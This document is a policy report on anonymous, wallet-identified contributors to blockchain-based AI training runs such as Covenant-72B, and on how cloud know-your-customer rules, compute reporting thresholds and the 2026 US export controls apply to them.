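# Anonymous contributors in crypto AI training networks and the oversight of computing power

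## Wallets, training networks and compute oversight

Companies usually train large AI models in data centres, on thousands of specialised chips that one firm owns or rents. Since about 2024, groups of separately owned computers have also begun training a model together over the internet. In these training networks, a blockchain, which is a shared public record that no single party keeps, manages participation and payment. Some training networks are permissionless, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware may join without approval or an identity check. A contributor joins under a wallet address, an identifier that stands for a cryptographic key and carries no legal name. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest model yet trained in this way, with 72 billion parameters, on a blockchain named Bittensor.

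Government oversight of AI computing developed around data centres. It assumes that a company renting out chips can find out who its customers are, and that every large training run has a developer who can file a report. Both assumptions are less reliable when a run's contributors are identified only by wallet addresses. How much less reliable depends on what a wallet proves about a contributor and why regulators wanted the names.

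### Keys, signatures and the ledger

A wallet starts as a pair of keys. Software on the user's own machine picks a private key at random and computes a public key from it. Reversing the computation is infeasible, so the user can publish the public key without revealing the private one. To get an address, many blockchains run the public key through a hash function, which turns any input into a short and practically unique string. On a permissionless blockchain, no registry issues addresses. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, that users of these blockchains can generate as many key pairs, and so as many addresses, as they like.

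A contributor can show that she controls an address by signing a fresh message from the other party. Her software combines the message with her private key to produce a signature, which she sends back. The private key never leaves her machine. Anyone can check the signature against the message and her public key. The check succeeds only if the matching private key made the signature, and it fails if even one character of the message has changed. Bittensor's *Wallets and keys* gives a command that signs the word "hello" and another that verifies the signature against an address, and neither takes a name as input.

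The other party has therefore learned that someone had access to the private key, but not who it was, whether the same person used the key last month, or how many people have a copy. A standard Bittensor wallet can be rebuilt on any computer from a 12-word phrase, the mnemonic, and the documentation states that "Whoever holds the mnemonic owns the funds." A firm can share a key among its staff, and a thief can copy one. When a Bittensor guide tells users that "your private key is your identity", it means that users who lose the key lose access permanently, which is different from what a bank means by identity.

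Bittensor also splits the wallet into two keys. The coldkey holds the money and stays offline where possible, while the hotkey is stored on the working machine and signs day-to-day operations. When a hotkey registers with a subnet, one of the task-specific networks that make up Bittensor, it receives a numbered slot called a UID. One coldkey can control many hotkeys, and its owner can replace a hotkey with a new one and keep the registration. The same person may therefore contribute under different identifiers over time.

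Contributors to these networks are better described as pseudonymous than anonymous. The difference matters a good deal for oversight, because pseudonymous acts, unlike anonymous ones, can be linked to one another through a shared key. Yaga and colleagues make this distinction for Bitcoin, where users are nameless but their account identifiers and transactions are all public. On Bittensor, anyone can enter a coldkey's public key on a website and read that wallet's public record. If an address has earned rewards for six months and someone later links it to a name, for example through a currency exchange that checked a passport, the name attaches to the whole six-month history.

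The ledger records that history. In its simplest form, it is a list of transactions, each with the addresses involved, the amount and the sender's signature. A blockchain groups transactions into blocks, and every block contains a hash of the one before. Altering an old entry changes its block's hash and breaks the link to every later block. Many computers keep full copies of the ledger and will reject an altered version, so in practice nobody rewrites old entries as the list grows.

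A ledger can hold short data other than payments. Bittensor's ledger holds registrations and the scores that validators submit. Validators are the participants who grade contributors' work and so decide who earns what. The ledger protects an entry only after it is recorded. It can establish that a certain key signed a certain statement at a certain time, but not that the statement is true. Large files are kept off the chain. Contributors to Covenant-72B, for example, put their model updates in ordinary cloud storage.

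### How distant computers train one model

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters in many small steps, each based on a batch of text. The usual way to share this work among machines is data parallelism, in which each machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own portion of the text. After each step, the machines average their changes so that the copies stay identical. Inside a data centre, this averaging takes little time because the cabling is very fast.

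Synchronising the copies of a model after every batch is very slow over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a batch takes 4 seconds to process and synchronisation takes 60, so the machines spend 6.25% of the time computing and the rest waiting. In an extreme case, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that this method would need about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, at a household upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

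The remedy is to synchronise rarely. If the machines in the first example exchange results once every 500 steps, about every 33 minutes, they compute for more than 97% of the time. Done naively this ruins the model, because the copies drift apart in between. DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, keeps the drift under control with two separate update rules, one for the local steps and one for the shared model. Write θ for the shared parameters at the start of a round. Contributor *r* trains alone for a set number of steps and arrives at θ_r. The pseudo-gradient is the difference between the two, Δ_r = θ − θ_r. In the simplest version, *R* contributors exchange their pseudo-gradients and everyone computes the same new model:

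θ_new = θ − α × (Δ_1 + … + Δ_R) / R

Here α sets how far the shared model moves. When α is 1 and the pseudo-gradients are uncompressed, the new model is the average of the local models.

Contributors also reduce the data they send. Covenant-72B used 30 local steps per round and a compression scheme that keeps 64 of every 4,096 values, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This makes an update about 146 times smaller than sending all 4,096 values at 32 bits each. The contributor's machine stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's update.

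It is less clear how much this reduces the model's quality. Epoch AI calculates from a study by Charles and colleagues (2025) that going from one copy of the model to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the same trend is naively extended to 10,000 copies, training would take six times the computation to get an equal result. Kryś and colleagues cite the same study as finding that these methods beat ordinary data parallelism in certain settings and improve as models grow. The two readings are compatible, since one is about the number of copies and the other about the size of the model, but the number of copies is a concern for a network meant to attract thousands of contributors.

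Synchronising rarely also leaves less network traffic for an outsider to notice. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on computers that exchanged updates over the internet once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues observe that an organiser could deliberately delay exchanges to obscure any pattern in the traffic.

### One coordinator or many owners

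The same techniques serve two different kinds of project, and Kryś and colleagues wrote partly to stop policymakers confusing them. In *distributed* training, one central entity coordinates a run across several distant sites. NVIDIA, for instance, trained its Nemotron-4 340B model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept over 96% of the speed of a single site. A regulator would still find one company in charge of such a run. In *decentralised* training, a community supplies the computers and no central entity coordinates them.

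That definition covers both who owns the machines and who is in charge, and real projects do not always meet both parts. Kryś and colleagues give INTELLECT-1 as their example of decentralised training, but Lidin and colleagues note that its participants were whitelisted, meaning that an organiser had approved each one. Control can also be less visible, as when all synchronisation passes through a single server or an organisation assigns tasks and monitors the machines. In mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues judged that no training protocol had become fully decentralised, although at least one developer had stated this as a goal.

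Covenant-72B did away with the whitelist. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which describes its training method, the blockchain handled adding, coordinating and rewarding contributors. The run still had an organiser, the company Covenant AI, which designed it and published the results under its staff's own names. Covenant AI quit Bittensor in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control behind a show of openness, as The Block reported in *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Among other things, Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended emissions, the network's payments, to Covenant AI's subnets. Steeves denied having the power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Whoever is right about the payments, open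 entry should not be taken as proof that nobody is in charge, because a network can admit anonymous contributors even when the people who wrote its rules are publicly known.

### Why regulators look to computing power

GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* bases its case for oversight on the fact that chips are physical objects, while the other main ingredients of an AI model, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hard to see. Advanced training takes tens of thousands of chips, too many to buy or run unnoticed. Very few companies can make these chips, and a government can count them or keep them from a particular buyer. Kryś and colleagues add that the largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much electricity as 80,000 households use.

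Ownership is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They use some of it themselves and rent some out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how Google, for example, divides its chips between its own projects and cloud customers. A government that wants to know who is training AI models can therefore learn a lot from these few companies.

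Lawmakers have based two kinds of duty on these facts. The first is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires a business to verify its customers' identities, as in banking. The obvious business to regulate here is the infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider, which rents out computing, storage or networking. The second requires developers to report a training run, or submit to closer scrutiny, once the run passes a compute threshold. The threshold is usually measured in total floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations on decimal numbers used in training. Common types of model need roughly six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of training text, so INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, explains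 that this number can serve as a proxy for which systems deserve extra testing. The EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since repealed, both set such thresholds.

The duties complement each other. A provider knows who pays the bill but may know little about what the chips are doing. The developer knows that, but has to come forward to report it. An official with both sets of records could compare them.

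A determined developer could slip between the two even without a blockchain, by splitting one run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a modest customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens this "compute structuring" to breaking up bank deposits to stay under the reporting limit, and warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, large runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. A permissionless run produces much the same pattern without anyone trying to evade oversight. If a contributor rents a few servers, the provider may know who that customer is but not who the other contributors are or what model they are building. A contributor who owns the hardware has no provider, and the organiser need not rent any of the training chips.

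The developers of these networks are open about wanting to weaken control over computing power. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which describes one such protocol, cites the argument that computing power is easy to detect and control, then states that decentralised training "attacks this bottleneck directly". In December 2025, however, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the leading ones. It found that the computation used in decentralised runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. The gap would close in five and a half years if both trends held, but Epoch AI doubted that the networks could gather enough hardware to close it this decade. Kryś and colleagues also expect the biggest companies to stay ahead. A more immediate problem, which Epoch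 AI also raises, is that rules governments enforce through large data centres cannot reach models small enough for these networks to train, and the size of such models is rising.

Two questions recur below. The first is whether wallet-based runs fall outside the duties to identify customers and report large runs, or whether some provider, organiser or validator still has those duties. The second is whether the ledger can make up for missing names, since the duties were meant to provide a responsible person, the amount of computing used and an account of the resulting model, while the ledger records addresses, times, scores and payments.

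## What deployed networks ask of contributors

Covenant AI opened the Covenant-72B run on 12 September 2025. In *Checkpoint-One*, an early progress report on the run, the company wrote that anyone in the world could take part without approval, but that a contributor would need at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, or equivalent hardware, to be competitive. A regulator who read only that the run was open to anyone would greatly overestimate how many contributors took part.

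### One contributor's path through Covenant-72B

A new contributor creates a coldkey and a hotkey on her own computer, then registers the hotkey with Subnet 3, the part of Bittensor that hosted the run, and receives a UID. Other training subnets on Bittensor work in much the same way. The registration command in *Swarm9*, a public code repository for one of them, takes a wallet name, a hotkey and the subnet's number. The wallet name is only a label that the user makes up. Connito AI also tells newcomers to its subnet to create keys first and then register.

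Next she needs a server. Each contributor to Covenant-72B spread a complete copy of the model, and the extra values that training requires, over eight B200s. Lidin and colleagues report that some contributors used more. Validators received only pseudo-gradients and could not see the machines, so they could not directly enforce the eight-chip minimum. Somebody with a slower server could register but would struggle to earn anything.

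She also opens a storage bucket, a kind of online folder, with Cloudflare's R2 service. She posts on the ledger the bucket's location and a key for reading it, so every other participant can download from it. A contributor to Swarm9, which also uses R2, must enter a Cloudflare account number and a secret key for writing to the bucket. If she owns her server, opening the Cloudflare account may be the only step that makes her a customer of an ordinary company.

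The organisers have already converted the training text to tokens and put it in online storage. The contributor downloads the portions assigned to her and trains for a fixed 20 minutes. On the standard settings, that covers 30 steps and about 12 million tokens. Her software compresses the pseudo-gradient and uploads it to her bucket. A validator scores the uploads and announces which ones it has selected. Every contributor then downloads the selected pseudo-gradients and applies them to her copy of the model. Lidin and colleagues put the average exchange at 70 seconds, so the servers spent about 94.5% of their time training.

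Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but this exchange seems to need a faster internet connection. At their stated compression, one update to a 72-billion-parameter model is still about 2 gigabytes, and in a full round each contributor has to download 19 of them from the others, or about 37 gigabytes. At 500 megabits per second, that alone would take ten minutes. The timings would make sense if the limits were meant to be in megabytes, which would mean contributors had connections of several gigabits per second. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, a blog post from BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure, describes "anonymous miners on home internet connections". Whichever unit is right, that is hard to believe of people running eight B200s each.

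The validator's score depends mainly on whether the model predicts text better after it includes the contributor's update. The validator also checks that the contributor's copy of the model is up to date, and compares how much the update improves predictions on the assigned text and on other text. This comparison helps catch people who copy someone else's upload. The scores go on the ledger, and Bittensor's protocol pays out tokens based on them. The contributor does not have to give the network a name at any point between registering and being able to spend the tokens.

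### How many took part

The organisers capped each round at 20 contributors. On average, 24.4 were active and the validator selected 16.9 of them. Some of the surplus was deliberate, because the organisers had set the rewards so that a replacement would be ready whenever somebody dropped out. Other uploads failed the checks, were of low quality or looked like copies. Over the whole run, at least 70 UIDs contributed to the model. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a minimum because a UID can change hands, and the count doesn't show how many people or firms were behind the wallets.

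A full round therefore used about 160 chips at the standard size, a tiny number for a large AI company. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the resulting model in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, as basically a standard one that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 and "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". The test results support this description. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

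The organisers struggled to fill even 20 places. Midway through the run, they saw that they had fewer contributors than planned and would need longer to reach the target amount of text. They held the learning rate, which sets the size of each local training step, constant for 13,500 steps before letting it fall again.

Staying to the end would have cost each contributor roughly $96,000 in server rent, before any income from crypto tokens. On the published settings, 16.9 contributors process about 200 million training tokens per round, so 1.1 trillion take about 5,500 rounds, or some 80 days without interruption. The estimate uses the mid-2026 rent of about $50 an hour that Steffen Cruz gives in *Orion-100B* for a server with eight B200s.

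The figure of 1.1 trillion tokens is an estimate. Contributors send in only pseudo-gradients, and they may speed up their own software, so nobody can count exactly how much text each of them has processed. Covenant AI estimated the total from the number of active contributors and its recommended settings, with a correction for failed uploads. When it noticed contributors getting faster, it shortened the time they had for processing, partly to make the estimate more reliable.

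### The smaller run that came first

Many of the same people had already tried open admission on a much smaller model. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe a run named Templar, also on Bittensor, that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They write that any user with an internet connection could contribute "without needing approval, coordination, or identification". To their knowledge, it was the first truly permissionless run to train a language model from scratch.

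The organisers gave contributors a basic training script that contributors could change. Each round was long enough for a single H100, an NVIDIA chip one generation older than the B200, to process more than the script's default of about 400,000 tokens. The run lasted 20,000 rounds, and in each round the pseudo-gradients of the 15 highest-scoring contributors were added to the model. Validators had time to examine only five contributors closely per round, so they kept a running ranking from round to round. The crypto tokens paid out had real market value.

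The phrase about coordination is true only of joining. A contributor could rewrite her software, but if her copy of the model drifted from the validator's, her score fell and her updates soon stopped counting. Lidin and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the organisers can introduce a new rule through the scoring and expect contributors to follow it. Contributors could ignore the upload deadline, for example, but they earned less if they did.

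The admission rule stayed the same from Templar to Covenant-72B, while the equipment needed to compete rose from one H100 to eight B200s. Most of this growth occurred because the design requires every contributor to hold the whole model, which had become 60 times larger. Templar's reward scheme also deliberately favoured large contributors. Rewards increased faster than scores, so a person with ten chips would earn more by pooling them in one strong entry than by registering ten weak ones.

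### Who can join other runs

Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with two earlier runs over the internet, both of which they describe as whitelisted. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 servers with a total of 112 H100s. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the Psyche network, was a run they still described as ongoing in March 2026.

Prime Intellect announced the INTELLECT-1 training run with the words "Anyone can now contribute resources". The same announcement thanked named partners, including Hugging Face, for supplying computing power, and directed other volunteers to the company's own platform. A company can publicly invite anyone to offer machines and still decide whose to use. Approval matters more for oversight than the invitation does, because it at least gives the company a chance to ask contributors who they are.

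Gensyn, another blockchain project, launched its main network in April 2026. According to BlockEden.xyz, it reported capacity equal to more than 5,000 H100s on the first day. That is far more hardware than Covenant-72B used, but Gensyn is a marketplace that matches computing jobs with machines and aims to prove that each job ran correctly. Its capacity is spread across whatever jobs customers want to run, so the total is weak evidence of how large a model its contributors could train together.

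IOTA, which the company Macrocosmos runs on Bittensor's Subnet 9, is closer in purpose to Covenant-72B but doesn't require contributors to hold a complete copy of the model. It uses pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers among many machines, each passing its intermediate results to the next. This lets a contributor join with a single chip or an Apple computer. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that contributors may register at any time. A central program, the orchestrator, then assigns each of them a layer, starts each stage of the training and monitors every interaction between participants. Macrocosmos can therefore observe contributors much more closely than a validator could in Covenant-72B, although it has no greater need to know their names.

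In IOTA's Train at Home app, even the wallet is optional. According to Macrocosmos' *TAH Support and FAQs*, users need a Mac, with at least 16 gigabytes of memory recommended, but no account. To be paid, users paste in a coldkey address, and according to Macrocosmos' *TAH User Guide*, they receive a payout roughly every 24 hours if their balance is above a small minimum. They need a currency exchange account only to turn the tokens into cash, so any identity check is likely to come at that point and from a different company. Macrocosmos keeps the payout address and may also store a device's location and hardware details. If a user never connects a wallet, an investigator could learn more from those records than from the ledger.

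Running an open network at scale has proved difficult. Macrocosmos launched IOTA in June 2025 with open admission and a target of 15 billion parameters, but Cruz recounts that it failed almost immediately because of both overload and deliberate attacks. The team scaled back to a test model of 1.5 billion parameters and ran more than 700 experiments on it. A year later the open version was still modest. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* describes a run that began on 3 June 2026 with 3 billion parameters and a target of 50 billion tokens.

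Macrocosmos used no outside contributors in its largest demonstration. It provisioned 48 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, in five US data centres and used them to train Orion-100B, a model with 100 billion parameters. It stopped the run after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. Cruz lists permissionless participation among the steps still to come. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but it was a test of the system rather than an attempt to finish a model, and it used far less computation. The estimates below assume six operations per parameter per token.

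| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors |
| Templar | 1.2 billion | 100–200 billion | 0.7–1.4 × 10²¹ | Anyone |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone |
| IOTA, open run of June 2026 | 3 billion | 50 billion (target) | 9 × 10²⁰ (target) | Anyone |
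| IOTA, Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | Macrocosmos only |

Covenant-72B took about 700 times as much computation as Orion-100B. It also took more than either of the whitelisted runs, so there is no sign in this small group that organisers must vet contributors to reach a larger scale. IOTA's first launch suggests the opposite, perhaps because it used a pipeline, in which one unreliable machine holds up all the machines that depend on its results. In Covenant-72B, the validator could leave out a bad update.

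### Subnet 3 after Covenant AI

After Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, Jacob Steeves, the network's co-founder, rebuilt Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily, a news site about Bittensor, quotes his promise on the chat service Discord: "We are going to train 1 Trillion." He was referring to a model with a trillion parameters, about 14 times as many as Covenant-72B has. In April, BlockEden.xyz reported that the training run would take place in mid-to-late May.

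On 2 June the subnet instead began a competition to improve a much smaller model. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the description published with the finished model, gives its size as 8.6 billion parameters, despite the "10B" in the name. Contributors worked separately rather than training the model together in rounds. Each took the current best version, trained it further in private and submitted the result as a challenger. An evaluator tested both versions on the same text, and the challenger took over only if it predicted that text better by a set margin. In 70 days the subnet held 2,163 of these contests, and the leader changed 203 times. Under the rules TAO Daily describes, the current leader receives all of the subnet's payments.

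Teutonic lets contributors choose their own training script, dataset, training time and hardware, so it is easier to join than the older design, Templar. Templar had a minimum hardware requirement, but Covenant AI accepted equivalent machines and some contributors exceeded the minimum, so TAO Daily overstates the rule when it says contributors had to use identical machines. Teutonic also produced a better model, which averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks against 57.6% for Templar's Covenant-72B.

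Teutonic leaves much less for an outsider to examine, however. In Covenant-72B, each contributor uploaded an update about every 21 minutes, and a validator checked it against text that the organisers had chosen. A Teutonic contributor submits a finished model. The network can establish that the model is better than the last one, but not how long the contributor trained it, on what chips or with what text. dendriteholdings does not name the 12 datasets in the competition's data configuration either. Nobody can calculate the total computation for Teutonic-I in the way used for the other runs in the table.

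The subnet's next model is larger, with about 110 billion parameters. It uses roughly 7.3 billion of them for any one token, according to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a description on a user's page at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In August 2026 the parameters were still random numbers for contributors to start training from. The subnet has not yet produced the promised trillion-parameter model.

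As of December 2026, Covenant-72B is therefore the largest model from a completed permissionless run. It very probably also used the most computation, though the gap in Teutonic-I's records makes this impossible to confirm. To match it, the Teutonic contributors would have had to process a combined total of about 9 trillion tokens in 70 days, including all the losing entries.

### What the open run relied on

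Cruz writes that Covenant-72B was permissionless "in the protocol sense" but that "almost no one can join". He is promoting a competing design, but the participation figures support him. The run had 20 places, each requiring a server that cost $50 an hour to rent, and at times some places went unfilled. Such servers are expensive enough that many contributors probably rented them, in which case the people behind some of the wallet addresses were customers of cloud companies.

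All of the contributors' updates for Covenant-72B also went through one company, the storage provider Cloudflare. The Templar paper gives good practical reasons for using commercial storage. Contributors do not have to configure their firewalls to accept connections from strangers, downloads are fast around the world, and each upload carries a reliable time. Lidin and colleagues also concede that the system can be only as reliable as the storage provider. Cloudflare had an account for every bucket, and contributors had published the buckets' locations for all participants to see, so it could in principle connect a contributor on the ledger to one of its own customers. That does not establish how much it knew about the customer. The network does not have to depend on Cloudflare, because the software uses a storage format that other companies support. A later run could move elsewhere or spread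 its buckets over several providers.

Covenant AI itself kept control of the training throughout. It changed the learning rate and the time allowed for processing, and when progress stalled late in training, it cut α, the setting that determines how far the shared model moves each round, from 1 to 0.65. It also ran the last stage of training offline, without the network, to turn the raw model into a chatbot. That stage used about 15 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the total, but it produced the version that most people would want to use.

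The leading validator had the most direct power over what went into the model. Validators on Bittensor have to put up a stake, a sum of tokens that they can lose if they behave dishonestly. Several of them may grade contributors, and the protocol combines their grades to decide who gets paid. In Templar, control of the model was less decentralised than payment, because only the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of contributors whose updates everyone should apply. It also published the checkpoints, the saved copies of the model that newcomers and stragglers need to catch up.

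Covenant-72B kept this arrangement for checkpoints. Covenant AI wrote that the job went to the validator with the largest stake "or the most trustworthy one", but did not explain who would judge trustworthiness. Relying on one participant soon caused problems, because the 72-billion-parameter model strained the validator's hardware. The validator sometimes ran out of memory, and contributors could then fall out of step with the shared model. In the Templar paper, Lidin and colleagues had explained that they chose a single validator for simplicity and that later versions could decentralise both of its tasks.

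## What the customer-identification rules for cloud computing cover

Cloud companies may know who some of Covenant-72B's contributors are, even though those contributors are anonymous on the network. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, but it appears never to have finalised the proposal. It did adopt an export control, in force since 19 November 2026, that gives data centres outside the United States a reason to check whether their larger customers come from China or another country under a US arms embargo. A contributor with eight chips is a small customer by this standard.

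### Bank checks for cloud customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for a KYC rule on computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The US government would require compute providers to verify who their largest customers were, keep records, and report any customers that looked high-risk. The checks would apply only to customers above a threshold, which the government would adjust over time to cover only frontier development.

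Egan and Heim compared this with the existing policy of restricting chip sales. Once a chip has left the country, the seller can do little about how the buyer uses it. A cloud company keeps the chip, so it can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut the customer off at any time.

The scheme suits a customer who rents thousands of chips from one company. In an open training run, each contributor supplies a small amount of computing, so a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary developers would exempt the contributors too. Lowering it to eight B200s would cover the contributors, but also many start-ups and university groups that rent the same kind of server for their own work. Even then, a provider would have to ask the customer, or look at what the server was doing, to discover that the rental was one-twentieth of a larger training run.

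### The draft rule of January 2024

Commerce's proposal went further than Egan and Heim's because its identity check had no threshold. It applied to any US person offering an IaaS product and covered free trials as well as paid accounts. It would have required providers to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and IP addresses, use them to decide whether the customer was foreign, and verify the identity of any who were. For corporate customers, providers would also have had to identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who held at least a quarter of the company or had substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same checks.

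The payment details included cryptocurrency wallet addresses. A provider following the draft would have kept some of these addresses on file with verified names, a link that a blockchain does not provide. A contributor could still have avoided this link by paying for the server by card or from a different wallet than the one used to join the training run. But a single payment from the same wallet could have tied the contributor's name to that wallet's long public record of transactions.

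The draft might also have reached contributors who owned their servers, because of where they stored their updates. Every contributor to Covenant-72B needed a storage bucket at Cloudflare, an American company. The draft defined an IaaS product as one that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets customers run software of their choosing. A bucket provides storage, but customers can't run software in it, which suggests that it falls outside the definition. In its commentary on the draft, however, Commerce favoured a broad reading and extended the term to content delivery networks, which hold copies of web pages close to their readers. Under that reading, Cloudflare would have had to verify every foreign contributor.

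A separate part of the draft would have required a provider to tell Commerce within 15 days if it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious hacking. The report would have covered the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run, the type of chip and the security precautions.

Commerce left the technical definition of such a model for later. In the meantime, the definition came from the executive order behind this part of the draft. Training had to take more than 10²⁶ operations, about 200 times as many as Covenant-72B used, and it had to run on a cluster of machines in a single data centre, joined by very fast cables and capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A run spread over the internet could not have met the data-centre condition, however large it was.

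The public had until April 2024 to comment on the draft. President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting duty in January 2025. The revocation did not affect the identity checks, which rest on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce could still finalize them. It appears not to have done so, which leaves American cloud companies without a general duty to verify their foreign customers.

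### From shipped chips to rented ones

Export controls came to cover cloud computing by a different path, after years of not applying to it. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the earlier exclusion to a January 2009 advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers export controls. BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power through a cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. On this view, an export required something to leave the country, such as a machine or a copy of some code. A remote user who ran software on an American server without downloading any of it received neither. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Virginia or Malaysia.

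BIS began to address remote users in January 2026, in a rule about selling chips to China. BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of refusing licences for moderately powerful chips, such as NVIDIA's H200, with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The Federal Register text requires the buyer to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that this condition was written with cloud companies and data centres that rent out the chips in mind. The buyer needs its customers' names because it has to screen them against US lists of prohibited parties.

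The most explicit know-your-customer duty now in force for AI computing binds data centres in China and Macau. A contributor who rented H200s from one of them should have to prove her identity. The duty does not cover the B200s specified for Covenant-72B, because they are too powerful to qualify for this kind of licence.

Another gap let Chinese companies abroad rent advanced chips that they could not freely buy. A Chinese firm's branch in Singapore, for example, could rent them from a Singaporean firm. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply these chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US government's list of countries under an arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries on that list, including China, Iran and North Korea. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip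 License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the requirement also applies to these companies' subsidiaries, wherever they operate.

### The licence requirement in § 744.24

BIS moved to close that route in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which adds section 744.24 to Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country now needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing "to or for" certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote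 Access* (2026) reports that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed.

The location test applies to the customer. BIS wrote that the control applies to data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes them as being in the embargoed countries. The rule covers a Chinese-owned company that rents enough chips in Norway, but not a French company that rents in the same building.

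This section doesn't seem to cover data centres in the United States, despite the phrase "wherever located". BIS describes its purpose as controlling computing power in foreign data centres. The licence requirement applies to exports, onward shipments and transfers within a foreign country, which would not include delivering American chips to a data centre in Ohio. If that reading is right, a Chinese company can still rent computing power in the United States without anyone needing a licence under this section.

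In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a person consciously disregards the facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A chip seller therefore takes a risk if it never asks what a data centre does. It is in a much better position if it asks sensible questions and receives convincing false answers, although no court or agency has yet applied the test to this rule.

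The rule still applies if a data centre buys its chips first and finds Chinese customers later. Once it begins to provide those customers with more than the permitted volume, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence. Morrison Foerster note that this holds even for someone who took no part in the original sale. It also holds for chips inside a foreign-made machine, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content does not apply.

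Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legality of these older arrangements significant but contestable, so the first disputes may well concern them. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, but has no similar exemption for training an open language model.

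The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, where BIS sees a raised risk that buyers will pass them on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS's summary mentions no minimum quantity for this part of the rule, so it may apply even to the transfer of a single server.

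The rule's origin adds some doubt about how BIS will interpret it. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that another body wrote. It is also an interim final rule, which took effect at once but is open to public comment until 19 January 2027. BIS may still change any of its terms.

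### What a data centre has to find out

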